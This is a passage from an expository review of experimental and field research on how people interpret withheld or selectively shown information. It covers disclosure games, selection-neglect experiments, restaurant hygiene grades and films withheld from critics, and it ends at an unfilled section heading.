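The ranges are wide because receivers could guess only in half steps. With fixed roles, a guess of 2 is the best choice for anybody whose naivety is between about 4% and 59%, so the guess cannot distinguish among them. The estimates for individuals, most of which are near no naivety or full naivety, have the same limitation. These estimates correlate moderately with the players' stated beliefs (0.52 for fixed roles and 0.32 overall).

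Additional sessions with 212 people at New York University produced almost the same over-guessing, 0.45 points. In those sessions, 26 players made one more guess about a withheld number, this time with no sender who stood to gain from a high guess. If players had been guessing high out of generosity to senders, their guesses should have fallen, but the average rose by 0.2 points, a change that could be due to chance. Risk aversion also explains little, since Jin and colleagues calculated that a moderately risk-averse receiver should guess only about 0.06 points higher than a risk-neutral one.

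### Higher stakes and more numbers

People might not think hard for a few cents. To test this, the experimenters paid the 57 receivers with fixed roles ten times the usual rate for one more guess about a withheld number. The receivers lost 9.3% of what the best guess would have earned, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that was not statistically significant. Senders improved, with their loss falling from 5.5% to 3.4%. But even these stakes were low. A perfect guess paid the receiver $4.40 instead of 44 cents, and each receiver guessed only once.

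In a version with ten possible secret numbers, 84 players changed roles and received no feedback. When senders stayed silent, receivers guessed 3.42 on average, while the withheld numbers averaged 2.62. This error of 0.80 points was larger than in the five-number game, but less than twice as large. The naive guess was also higher, at 5.5, so the average guess was only about 28% of the way from the correct average to the naive guess, compared with 40% in the five-number game.

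### Learning from results

Receivers improved most when they saw the result of each guess. The next table gives over-guessing after silence in each third of the game.

| Version | Rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Changing roles, feedback | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

In the last 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 1.50 after silence, almost exactly the 1.46 average of the withheld numbers. But unraveling was still incomplete, since in the last five rounds senders reported every 3 but only two thirds of the 2s.

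Players with feedback learned quickly from their mistakes, but the learning looks slow when counted in rounds because they had few chances to make those mistakes. They were receivers about half the time, and each faced silence only seven or eight times on average in the whole session. Those who found out they had guessed too high sharply lowered their guess the next time a sender stayed silent.

Receivers who got feedback may not have understood why lower guesses worked. At the end, they still thought senders had reported only 32% of 2s, when the true figure was 50%. In an earlier revision of the study, Jin, Luca and Martin concluded that feedback moved behavior toward equilibrium without making people less naive about senders' strategies. Receivers who have learned only to guess lower may have to learn again in a new situation, as Li and Schipper's participants did when they moved from two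 quality levels to four.

Taking turns as the sender did not noticeably improve receivers' guesses after silence. Without feedback, they guessed 2.24 when roles were fixed and 2.28 when roles changed. No one in a fixed role received feedback, so the experiment does not show how fast receivers would learn from it if they had never been senders.

General statistics did not help either. After round 45, players who had changed roles saw how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, from which they could have calculated the average withheld number. Over the next five rounds, the average guess after silence rose from 2.13 to 2.17 among players without feedback and from 1.43 to 1.61 among those with it, but neither change was statistically significant. In the first version of the paper, from 2015, however, Jin and colleagues had reported that such information improved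 receivers' inferences.

### Experiments that came closer to unraveling

Some earlier experiments came closer to full disclosure. In one by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), a seller chose whether to disclose an asset's quality before buyers bid for it in an auction. Jin and colleagues cite it as a case where both prices and quality levels unraveled. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, say that unraveling in the same experiment was incomplete, mainly because buyers were unsophisticated, but that the problem tended to disappear as people learned. They say the same of an experiment by King and Wallin (1991). The two accounts of the 1989 experiment are compatible if Jin and colleagues are describing where the market ended up and Farina and Leccese are describing how it started.

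These results fit those from the version of the five-number game that included feedback. But an auction is a less direct test of how people interpret silence, because bidders can pay too much or too little for other reasons. A market price also reflects the winning bid, so it may not show what the other buyers thought.

In a second 1991 experiment by King and Wallin, and in one by Dickhaut and colleagues (2003), the seller sometimes had no information to disclose. According to Farina and Leccese, the results broadly matched the theory, which predicts that some informed sellers will stay silent in such markets. These results are weaker evidence that people reason well about silence, because naive buyers make smaller mistakes when some sellers have nothing to disclose. If half of all senders in the 1-to-5 example have no proof, the correct estimate after silence is 2.57, not far below the naive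 estimate of 3.

Unraveling can also fail when receivers are not naive. In the labor-market experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, a computer played the employer and followed a fixed rule, so any failure must have come from the workers, who were the senders. Many of them still did not disclose when, in theory, they should have.

Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) studied senders who do not always want the highest estimate. If senders in the five-number game wanted the guess to be as close to 3 as possible, for example, those with a 1, 2, 4 or 5 would all like to withhold their number. If they all did, the withheld numbers would average 3, and a receiver who drew no inference from silence would be right on average.

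Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) changed the timing by having senders choose a rule for what to disclose before learning the facts. Senders had partial commitment power, meaning that the rule bound them only to some extent. Farina and Leccese list this experiment among the studies in which unraveling remained incomplete.

### Vague and complicated reports

The sender in the five-number game can only report the exact number or say nothing. If vague statements were allowed, a sender with a 2 could truthfully say "at least 2". A receiver who takes this at face value would estimate 3.5, the average of 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is higher than the naive estimate after silence. A skeptical receiver, like the buyers in Grossman's apple example, would estimate 2.

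Farina and Leccese report that unraveling was also incomplete in *Spin doctors*, an experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) in which senders could be vague. In an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011), senders could also lie. Jin and colleagues write that senders with intermediate values sometimes sent vague messages, which receivers misinterpreted.

Even a complete and truthful report can mislead if it is hard to read. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, required senders to report their information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose a complicated report more than half the time, and they gained from this because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading it. The analysis suggests that some receivers did not ask why a sender would choose a complicated report. A rule against silence would not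 protect these receivers, because senders could follow it and still make their reports hard to read.

### Two numbers instead of one

People may notice a missing grade more easily when another grade is posted next to it. Farina and Leccese tested this idea with 120 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Half played a version of the five-number game, with fixed roles and no feedback, for 50 rounds. In the other half, each sender had two independent numbers and could disclose both, one or neither. The receiver guessed both numbers, and one guess, chosen at random, counted for payment. All guesses had to be whole numbers.

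Senders disclosed low numbers more often when they had two numbers than when they had one. They reported 51% of 2s, up from 29%, and 16% of 1s, up from 6%, though the change for 1s is less certain. In 37% of rounds they disclosed exactly one of their two numbers, and they usually hid the lower one. About half of the numbers hidden in those rounds were higher than 1, whereas in equilibrium a sender who shows one number hides the other only if it is a 1.

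Senders disclosed more because they expected receivers to be suspicious. They predicted an average guess of 1.97 for numbers hidden together, but only 1.75 for a number hidden next to one that they showed. Receivers did not react this way:

| What the sender hid | Average hidden number | Average guess | Over-guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only number | 1.79 | 2.25 | 0.46 |
| Both numbers | 1.91 | 2.56 | 0.65 |
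| One of two numbers | 1.83 | 2.60 | 0.77 |

Receivers thought it fairly likely that the hidden number was higher than the one shown, although a sender who shows only one number has an incentive to show the higher one. They apparently treated the sender's decisions about the two numbers as unrelated.

Disclosure therefore rose from 57% to 65% without receivers becoming any more skeptical, though the disclosure rates alone might have suggested that they had. The average overestimate rose slightly, from about 0.20 to 0.25 points, when errors about hidden numbers are spread over all numbers, shown and hidden. With only 30 receivers in each group, this increase may not hold up in a larger experiment, but there is no sign that the additional number helped receivers interpret silence.

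Farina and Leccese also paid players for accurate beliefs and asked receivers what number they expected after silence. In the game with one number, receivers expected 1.99 on average but guessed 2.25. The beliefs come only from the last 20 rounds, and the restriction to whole numbers may account for some of the difference. Still, the difference suggests that mistaken beliefs about silence are not the only reason receivers guess too high.

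### How far the results carry

The basic finding has appeared in more than one laboratory. In games with one number from 1 to 5 and no feedback, players at Harvard, New York University and Maryland guessed about half a point too high on average. But the players were mostly American students guessing meaningless numbers for small amounts of money, so this result can't be used to estimate how much diners overrate a kitchen or investors overrate a firm.

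In some ways, the receiver's task is easier in the games than in ordinary life. The instructions tell players that the sender has the information and has chosen to leave the space blank, whereas a diner may know neither. In other ways, the task is harder, because receivers cannot read reviews, ask a friend or avoid a sender who misled them before. Receivers also have no stake in what the number turns out to be, whereas a patient or an investor may hope that the hidden news is good.

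Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, examined whether naivety varies systematically with the circumstances. Farina and Leccese say that a version of this work has realistic features like those of a field experiment, and they include it among the studies in which unraveling was incomplete.

People can also be much harsher about silence when they are judging a person. Harvard Magazine's *The Company We Keep* describes an experiment in which participants chose between potential dating partners who had been asked about bad behavior. They were much more likely to choose someone who answered every question than someone who declined to answer, even when the answer was "Frequently", which was about as bad as anything silence could have hidden. The participants seem to have treated the refusal as a sign of bad character, and the researchers found that people consider those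 who refuse to disclose very untrustworthy.

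## Laboratory studies of selected samples

The five-number game tested only concealment, but Farina and colleagues studied both concealment and selection in one experiment, so they could compare how badly people misread silence with how badly they misread selected evidence. They used the four letters described earlier, where As are common in the good state and Ds in the bad one.

### One or three letters from a pool of fifty

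The experimenters recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University for six versions of the game. The sender had N letters and could show up to K of them, where K was one or three and N was equal to K, ten or fifty. Each student played 30 rounds of one version in a fixed role. The sender saw the true state and the letters, then chose which letters to show. The receiver, who knew N and K, stated the probability that the state was good. Senders earned more when this probability was high, and receivers earned more on average when it was accurate. After each round, both saw the state and every letter the sender could have shown. The results below cover the last 15 rounds.

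Senders who had room for all their letters showed only about two thirds of them. They hid more than just Ds, since a sender who hid only Ds would have shown at least 73%. As the model predicts, senders rarely left spaces blank when they had more letters than spaces. With ten or fifty letters to choose from, they filled at least 95% of the spaces, and in the version with one space and ten letters, only one message in 510 was blank.

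Most senders filled the spaces with their best letters, but a minority did so only in the good state. In the bad state, these senders often showed their worst letters, even though showing As would have earned them more. Farina and colleagues call them "deception averse". With three spaces, they made up 9% of senders when there were ten letters and 17% when there were fifty. With ten letters, they earned about 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who nearly always showed their best letters. Since nobody could lie in this game, these senders seem to have disliked creating a false impression even with true evidence.

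Senders who refuse to show an A in the bad state also change what a receiver should believe. With fifty letters, if every sender shows an A, a receiver who sees one should put the probability of the good state at 0.50. If one sender in six refuses in the bad state, that probability rises to 1/(1 + 5/6), or 0.55.

Receivers did allow for selection. After a single A, their average guess fell from 0.82 with N = 1, where the face-value reading is correct, to 0.64 with N = 50. Farina and colleagues fitted a line to the senders' actual choices, which put the best guess with N = 50 at about 0.55. The average guess was thus about a third of the way from the best guess to the face-value reading. In the five-number game without feedback, it was about 40% of the way after silence.

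The next table gives the same comparison for all messages. It shows how many percentage points lower receivers' guesses were when N was larger than K than when N equaled K, for equally good letters.

| Version | Actual fall | Best fall | Actual as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 10 | 19 | 29 | 64% |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 17 | 26 | 66% |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 25 | 31 | 80% |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 28 | 43 | 65% |

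Receivers were too optimistic by similar amounts when senders hid evidence and when they selected it. After a blank message, receivers guessed 10 points too high with K = 1 and 15 points too high with K = 3. When senders had selected the letters, receivers guessed between 5 and 12 points too high. Neglecting selection does not explain all of this error, because receivers also guessed 5 points too high after seeing the only letter a sender had.

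Selection misled receivers more overall because they encountered it in nearly every round when N was larger than K. When N equaled K, they saw a blank message only about a third of the time in the one-letter version, and less often in the three-letter version. With K = 1, the average overestimate across all messages rose from 7 points to 12 with ten letters and to 10 with fifty. With K = 3, it rose from 5 points to 12 with fifty letters but stayed at 5 with ten. In that last case, an increase in receivers' errors appeared only after adjusting for the better letters they saw.

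Receivers also failed to use available information. With three letters selected from fifty, ideal guesses would have had a correlation of 0.39 with the true state, largely because of the deception-averse senders, but the correlation for actual guesses was 0.15.

### A simulated disclosure law

A law that makes senders fill every space would change little when they have more letters than spaces (N > K), because they already fill nearly all of the spaces. Farina and colleagues simulated such a law for the version with one letter and one space, where senders had hidden about a third of the letters. The simulated senders and receivers behaved like those in the experiment. Without the law, the correlation between receivers' guesses and the true state was 0.32.

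Forcing every sender to show the letter left the correlation at 0.32. It rose to 0.34 when Farina and colleagues also assumed that receivers, who would no longer have to think about what a sender might be hiding, would interpret each letter correctly on average.

The law achieves so little because some of the silence it removes was informative. In the one-letter version, 18% of senders were deception averse, and they sometimes hid a good letter because they knew the state was bad. Forcing them to show it would mislead receivers. For perfectly rational receivers, the law would reduce the correlation from 0.46 to 0.44. The law has this drawback only when the sender knows more than the evidence can prove. In the five-number game, the number is all there is to know, so disclosing it can't mislead anyone who reads it correctly.

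### Why receivers correct too little

Receivers may correct too little because they do not think of the unseen evidence, find the correction too hard to work out, or misjudge the sender's motive. The letter game cannot separate these explanations, since any of them could produce a guess of 0.64. Farina and colleagues' mixture of rational and naive receivers fits the pattern of errors, but it does not explain why some receivers are naive.

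In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed the sender's motive by having a computer select the evidence by a rule that participants knew. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate the average of the six. They first saw one number and said whether they thought the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their answer. If there were fewer than three, it added others at random to make three.

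In one task, participants had to estimate the average of six numbers. They first saw a 150, so most answered "above 100". They then saw 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130, which is the estimate if the two missing numbers are ignored. But the missing numbers must be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate is (520 + 140)/6 = 110. The average participant estimated 119. Enke gave a comparison group the same information but showed them two 70s in place of the missing numbers. Their average estimate was 110, so arithmetic was not the main problem.

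Over eight such tasks, the average estimate was about halfway between the correct one and the face-value one. Participants could therefore expect to earn only €6.33 from their estimates, against €10.32 in the comparison group. Across three similar versions of the experiment, 51 of the 224 participants (23%) most often gave the face-value estimate or something very close to it, and about a third were close to correct.

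Only 53% of the 224 participants gave at least three estimates out of eight that fit a single degree of neglect, and the rest were hard to classify. Of those who did fit, 87% showed either full neglect or none. Rounding may partly explain why so few fit a degree in between. Most participants gave multiples of ten, so someone who corrected halfway and then rounded would often have looked inconsistent.

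### Thinking of the missing numbers

Enke then tested whether participants overlooked the missing numbers or noticed them but could not correct for them. Most seem to have known how to do the necessary calculation. When he asked what ten numbers would average if all were above 100, or all below, almost 80% answered correctly.

In one test, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random, so numbers were still missing but the visible ones were no longer a selected sample. Participants knew that the numbers average 100 in the long run, so they should have counted each missing one as 100. But they were just as likely as before to average the visible numbers and ignore the rest, which suggests that the mistake did not come from difficulty in understanding selection.

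Another test changed the arithmetic without making it harder to infer the missing numbers. In both versions, half the possible numbers were 70s. The other half were all 130s in the simple version and ranged from 104 to 150 in the complex one. After an initial answer of "above", every missing number had to be a 70 in either version. A participant might see 130 four times in the simple version, and 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one.

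In the simple version, the median participant made no error, and the average error was 13% of the distance to the face-value estimate. In the complex version, the error was 25 to 30 percentage points higher. A third version used the complex numbers but drew only two of them, and its median error was also zero. Participants in the complex version seem to have been so busy with the numbers they saw that they forgot about the hidden ones.

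Finally, Enke added a hint to the instructions and the screen, reminding participants to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown. The median error fell from 50% of the distance to 10%, and the average error from 50% to 30%. Some of this improvement may have come from participants realizing what the experimenter considered important. Even so, many must have been able to make the correction once they thought of it. The remaining errors suggest that others found the correction too hard or did not understand why it was necessary.

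Experience helped less than the hint. Participants who first completed six tasks and learned the true average after each one did no better in the next eight tasks than those without feedback. In the five-number game, by contrast, feedback nearly eliminated the average error. One possible reason for the difference is that Enke's feedback gave only the average, so participants never directly saw the numbers they had overlooked. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people, but they rarely did.

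### When people do not know how the sample was selected

Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the exact rule that determined what they see. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much participants knew about the rule while keeping the evidence the same. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls. The number of red balls was 10, 40 or 60, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and put them back. It showed every red ball it drew but only one in ten of the blue ones. Participants then guessed how many red balls the urn contained.

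One group of 62 knew the rule. A second group of the same size knew only that they would not see every ball, and a third knew neither. Treating the visible balls as representative of the urn leads to a large error. In the long run, red balls make up about 53% of those participants see when the urn contains only 10 red balls, and 87% when it contains 40. After enough rounds, a naive participant should therefore guess 60 for any urn.

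| What participants knew | Guessed 60 red balls | Average guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31% | 38 | 55% |
| That some balls were missing | 53% | 46 | 47% |
| Neither | 57% | 48 | 39% |

The last column shows the share of participants who won the prize, which depended on one randomly chosen round. The correct frequency for a guess of 60 was about 33%, and the long-run average number of red balls was 37. Participants who knew the rule therefore showed no sign of neglecting selection on average, while the others guessed much too high. The guesses of the two groups that did not know the rule did not differ significantly.

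These two groups also grew no more suspicious as evidence of selection accumulated. Over ten rounds, a participant whose urn held 40 red balls would typically see about 20 red balls and 3 blue ones. If participants saw a random selection, even an urn with 60 red balls, the maximum, would produce a sample that red only about once in 200 tries. But all three groups were about equally confident in their guesses and became more confident over time. Among participants who did not know the rule, those who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking followed the face-value reading more closely.

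López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the selection rule may suspect a bias but ignore it because they have no good way to correct for it. This could explain why a warning had no clear effect in their experiment while a hint helped in Enke's. Enke's participants already knew the rule, so they could act on the hint. A participant who knows only that some balls are missing can't tell whether to raise or lower their guess.

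Knowing the selection rule appears to be enough when the problem is simple, but often not when it is harder. Enke's participants knew the rule and still neglected selection, but their problem was harder than the urn problem. Urn participants who knew that the computer had drawn five balls and shown all the red ones could work out that every missing ball was blue. In Enke's simple version, where the missing numbers were just as obvious, the median error was also zero.

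Individual guesses in the urn experiment fit the predictions much less closely than the averages did. Even among participants who knew the rule, only 57% of guesses matched the best guess. In the other two groups, about 60% of guesses matched the one expected from someone who took the sample at face value. With three possible answers, random guessing would match about a third of the time.

### Learning from projects that others chose

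A sample can also be selected without anyone intending to influence the person who sees it. People thinking of opening a restaurant can learn from existing restaurants but not from those nobody opened. In a 2018 model by Philippe Jehiel, investors estimate their chances of success from projects that others chose to carry out. Others chose projects that looked promising to them, so this record is too favorable, and investors who ignore the selection become overoptimistic.

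Barron and colleagues tested the model with 192 participants in Berlin. Each project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totaled at least 22, but an investor saw only one of the dice. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 29%. Only a 9 or a 10 gave a high enough chance, so a rational investor who was indifferent to risk would invest 20% of the time.

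When an investor's die shows a 6, the project succeeds only 15% of the time. But the investor's records cover only projects that other people invested in after seeing a different die. If those people invested whenever their own die showed at least a 6, 30% of the recorded projects for which the investor's die showed a 6 were successes. An investor who trusts this figure also invests at 6, and so passes on the same kind of favorable record to others. In the model's equilibrium, naive investors therefore invest half the time.

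Participants knew exactly how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the records. The table shows the share of possible die values at which they chose to invest in the last five rounds.

| Records that participants saw | Rational investor | Fully naive investor | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Only projects that others invested in | 20% | 50% | 36% |
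| The same, but one other investor was a computer that never failed | 20% | 58% | 42% |
| Only projects that others invested in, with everyone seeing the same die | 20% | 20% | 29% |

Selected records raised investment by 8 percentage points, about a quarter of the increase expected if participants had ignored the selection entirely. Participants also invested too often when they saw every project, which selection neglect cannot explain. Barron and colleagues suggest that some people simply like to invest. The differences in investment between the rows are therefore better evidence of selection neglect than the absolute levels of investment.

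The third row shows that one investor's good judgment can harm those who learn from that investor's results. The computer had access to all three dice and invested only in successes, which made the records look even better. In the last row, all investors judged projects by the same die, so the records for any given die value covered a representative set of projects, and the overinvestment due to selection disappeared. The error therefore arises when other people's decisions depended on information that the learner cannot see, not merely when the learner sees a record full of successes.

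The finding that most participants were at least partly naive comes from a second experiment, in which Barron and colleagues separated participants' beliefs from their taste for risk. Participants made investment choices and also chose between lotteries with stated odds. One lottery used the correct odds for the investment, and another used the odds that a naive investor would infer from the records. The closer a participant's investment choices were to their choices in the lottery with the naive odds, the more naive the researchers rated them.

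Esponda and Vespa (2018) studied a sample that depends partly on the participant's own choices. As Barron and colleagues describe the experiment, a participant and two computers decided together whether to invest in a risky project. When the computers' votes were related to the project's quality, the participant saw the results of an unrepresentative set of past projects, and participants again failed to allow for this. The task also required them to think about hypothetical situations and gave them a reason to experiment, so their mistakes are harder to attribute to selection neglect alone.

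### Whether people misjudge the sender's motive

Participants corrected too little for selection even when nobody was trying to persuade them, as with the computer in Enke's study and the investors in Barron and colleagues' study. People can therefore neglect selection without misjudging a motive, though misjudging one may make the error worse when someone does want to persuade them.

According to Farina and colleagues, Brown and Fragiadakis (2019) and Degan, Li and Xie (2023) compared evidence that a sender had selected strategically with evidence selected at random. When selection is random, taking the evidence at face value is correct, so any error must have another cause, such as careless arithmetic. The comparison shows whether people respond to strategic selection, but if they respond too weakly, it does not show whether they misjudged the sender's motive or failed to work out the right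 correction.

A better test of motive would compare a human sender with a computer that shows the best letters by a rule the receivers know. If receivers guess correctly with the computer but too high with the human, they must be misjudging what the human is trying to do. If they make the same mistake with both, they are failing either to think of the missing letters or to correct for them.

In one of the best-known cases of selection neglect, Koehler and Mercer (2009) studied how people respond when an investment company advertises only its best-performing mutual funds. Barron and colleagues report that both novice and expert investors failed to allow for this selection. Investors presumably know that a company advertises to attract their money, so ignorance of its motive is unlikely to explain the failure. They may not have thought about the company's other funds. López-Pérez and colleagues,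 citing the same study, argue that readers, especially experts, will probably conclude that a company picked its best funds if they learn that it runs 28 funds besides the two in its advertisement.

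## Markets in which sellers choose what to disclose

In real markets, researchers can often see which sellers stay silent and can sometimes find out what they withheld. Learning whether buyers treat silence as bad news is much harder, because sales figures don't show what buyers believed. Sellers may also have innocent reasons for silence that the laboratory games excluded, such as the cost of disclosing or uncertainty about their own quality. Buyers may not care about the missing fact or may never notice its absence.

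### Who stays silent

In the salad dressing market, unraveling stopped partway. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used supermarket data from before and after the United States required nutrition labels on most foods. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, so sellers of the less fatty ones had something to gain by labeling them.

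Cost and ignorance are poor explanations for why manufacturers left fat content off their high-fat dressings, since labels were cheap and manufacturers could easily find out how much fat the dressings contained. Buyers' indifference to fat does not fully explain it either. Sales of the fattest dressings fell once labels became compulsory, so at least some buyers did care.

In Maricopa County, Arizona, some of the restaurants with the best hygiene also chose not to disclose a grade. From October 2011, inspectors asked managers before each routine inspection whether they wanted a hygiene grade from A to D, which the county would post online. If a manager declined, the county's website listed the restaurant as "not participating" but still published the detailed results, from which a patient reader could work out the grade.

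Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, used the inspection results to work out the grades that restaurants did not disclose. Managers agreed to disclose their grade in 58% of inspections, with rates of 66% for an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D. Of the restaurants that declined, 49% would have received an A. These figures imply that about 61% of all inspections, and 69% of those with a posted grade, earned an A. A diner who read nothing into a missing grade would therefore overestimate the restaurant's chance of an A by about 12 percentage points, a much smaller error than assuming the worst.

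Part of this pattern has ordinary explanations. Disclosure was free, but the person who could approve it might have been out when the inspector arrived, and the result was not disclosed unless someone approved it. Managers also had to decide before they knew the result, although they could make a reasonable guess from the last inspection. A restaurant that had earned an A had a 73% chance of earning another, compared with 47% for one that had earned a B.

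None of this easily explains the pattern among restaurants that earned an A. Based on each restaurant's latest inspection, those with no violations disclosed their grade 60% of the time, while those with one to three minor violations did so 67% of the time. Bederson and colleagues interpret this as countersignaling, in which the best sellers stay silent to distinguish themselves from those who are merely good. An A covers both spotless and fairly clean kitchens. The owner of a spotless one may rely on customer reviews instead of advertising the grade, but an owner who is less sure of good reviews cannot risk staying silent. Consistent with this, A restaurants with better Yelp reviews and better inspection records were less likely to disclose.

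Whether a restaurant appears to have withheld its grade also depends on where the customer looks. The researchers checked 26 restaurants in one neighborhood and found that only seven, all with an A, displayed the grade card on the premises. Another 14 had let the county post their grade online but did not display the card, and six of these had a B or a C.

### How sales can reveal what buyers believe

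Suppose three unlabeled dressings contain 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving. A buyer who correctly interprets the missing labels expects 14 grams in each. This buyer underestimates the fat in the fattest dressing and overestimates it in the leanest, but is right on average. If each extra gram of expected fat reduces sales by the same amount, the three dressings together will sell as much as they would with labels. If buyers are too trusting and expect only 10 grams, the three will sell more than that.

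The test therefore requires sales figures for all the silent sellers and an estimate of what they would have sold if buyers had known the truth. A researcher can base that estimate on similar sellers who did disclose, or on the same sellers after a law forces them to disclose. Either comparison may also reflect differences other than what buyers knew.

### Films withheld from critics

Hollywood studios usually show films to critics in advance so that reviews appear by opening day. Sometimes a studio withholds a film from critics until its release, a practice called a cold opening. Critics' ratings then become available on the Monday after the first weekend. The first audiences have to choose without them, but researchers can still use them to assess how good the film was.

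Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that those withheld from critics before release earned 10% to 30% more at the US box office than their quality and other characteristics would predict. If moviegoers had interpreted the missing reviews correctly, these films should have earned no such premium on average.

A companion study, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), examined 1,414 films released from 2000 to 2009, of which 163 opened cold, meaning they were not screened for critics before release. After controlling for critics' and fans' ratings, number of theaters, production and advertising budgets, the fame of the stars, genre, competing films and release date, it found that cold-opened films took in about 20% more on the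 opening weekend and 29% more in total than films screened for critics. The average cold-opened film grossed $25 million, so even a small premium is worth far more than the few thousand dollars it costs to arrange a screening.

This comparison includes blockbusters that no studio would withhold from critics. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared cold-opened films with reviewed ones that had seemed about as likely to be withheld, and the premium rose to between 35% and 55%. These figures are differences in logarithms, and converting them exactly gives 43% to 70%.

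For films released from 2000 to 2005, the opening-weekend premium was only about 6%, which could easily be due to chance, and in the matched comparison the premium was slightly negative. Most of the evidence that moviegoers were too trusting comes from 2006 to 2009, when the opening-weekend premium was about 30%.

If missing reviews caused the premium, it should disappear in markets where reviews are already available. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* tested this with 856 films released up to mid-2006. It found a premium of about 15% in US theaters but none in Britain, Mexico or the US rental market, where films usually or always arrive later. However, the rental estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it does not firmly rule out a premium similar to the one in theaters. The 2013 study describes the premium abroad as less pronounced, especially in Mexico,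 rather than absent.

Fans also rated cold-opened films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable reviewed films. One would expect this if, without reviews, some people went to films they would have skipped had they known how bad they were.

### Other possible reasons for the film premium

Disclosure costs and sellers' ignorance of quality are less of a problem in the film study than in the restaurant study. The median film in the earlier draft cost $35 million to make, so the cost of screening it for critics is trivial by comparison. Studios also know roughly how audiences will react, because they almost always show their films to test audiences first. The head of one production company told the researchers that critics who see a bad film can only put people off. Moviegoers evidently care about quality too, since better-rated films earn more.

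The earnings premium for withheld films is about the same when quality is measured by fans' ratings instead of critics'. This suggests that the premium does not come from critics taking revenge on studios by rating withheld films too harshly, which would make the films look worse than they were and their earnings seem surprisingly high.

The ratings give little support to another possibility, that cold-opened films appeal to people whose tastes differ from those of critics. The correlation between fan and critic ratings is 0.51 for cold-opened films and 0.76 for reviewed films, but it is also 0.51 among reviewed films that critics disliked. It is probably lower for cold-opened films because nearly all of them are bad, so their ratings vary less.

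The explanation that a bad film had a good trailer is harder to rule out. Such a trailer could fill theaters on the opening weekend and leave fans disappointed, and it might work less well abroad once reviews were out. Brown and colleagues reason that a studio with such a trailer would spend heavily to show it, but cold-opened films with unusually large marketing budgets had smaller premiums. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation, because a good trailer need not cost more to show than a bad one. The researchers caution that they have not shown that withholding a film causes it to earn more.

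Moviegoers might also not notice whether a film has been reviewed. The earlier draft argues that people who miss reviews would miss them for all films, so reviewed bad films would disappoint fans as much as unreviewed ones, but they disappoint them less. This argument rules out moviegoers who never see reviews, but not those who read a review when there is one and otherwise don't think about it. They go to the same films as people who notice that a review is missing and infer nothing from it, so researchers cannot tell the two groups apart from ticket sales.

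### How far moviegoers and studios reasoned

Brown and colleagues also used the cognitive hierarchy model to estimate how many steps ahead studios and moviegoers were thinking. They measured quality by percentile, so a moviegoer who takes no steps of reasoning expects a cold-opened film to score 50. A moviegoer who takes one step expects 25, because studios would withhold films below 50 if audiences assumed that unreviewed films were average, and those films average 25.

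The table compares this model with an equilibrium model in which moviegoers expect every cold-opened film to be as bad as possible and studios withhold films from critics only by mistake.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of films opened cold | 6% | 18% |
| Their average quality percentile | 13 | 24 |
| Percentile moviegoers expected, according to the fitted model | 25 | 50 |
| Actual opening-weekend premium | 6% | 30% |
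| Premium predicted with limited reasoning | 11% | 18% |
| Premium predicted in equilibrium | −10% | −8% |

The equilibrium model predicts a penalty in both periods for cold opening (releasing a film without showing it to critics first), but there was a premium. A version in which moviegoers correctly estimated the average quality of withheld films fitted the data even worse, by a wide margin.

The best estimate for the earlier period is that moviegoers took 1.6 steps on average. This would mean about a fifth took no steps and about a third took one. Their average expectation was about a third of the way from the correct percentile to the naive one, close to the 40% found in the five-number game without feedback. But the estimate of 1.6 steps has a standard error of 9.9, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

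For the later period, the best estimate is zero steps of reasoning, which means that nobody inferred anything from the missing reviews. Even so, the model predicts a premium of only 18%, compared with the actual 30%. Either the model understates how much quality affects ticket sales, or withheld films had some other advantage. If they did, the estimate overstates how naive moviegoers were.

Studios seem to have overestimated how carefully audiences reason. In the earlier period, they acted as if moviegoers reasoned through 100 steps, the most the model allowed. In the later period the estimate fell to five, though it is again very imprecise. If audiences expected a cold-opened film to be average, a studio could have gained by withholding any below-average film, yet studios withheld fewer than one in five.

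Brown and colleagues suggest that studios were learning how trusting audiences are. They are not certain why audiences did not learn too. One possibility, they speculate, is that inexperienced moviegoers keep replacing those who have learned to be suspicious, since people aged 12 to 24 buy a third of all tickets.

### When disclosure becomes compulsory

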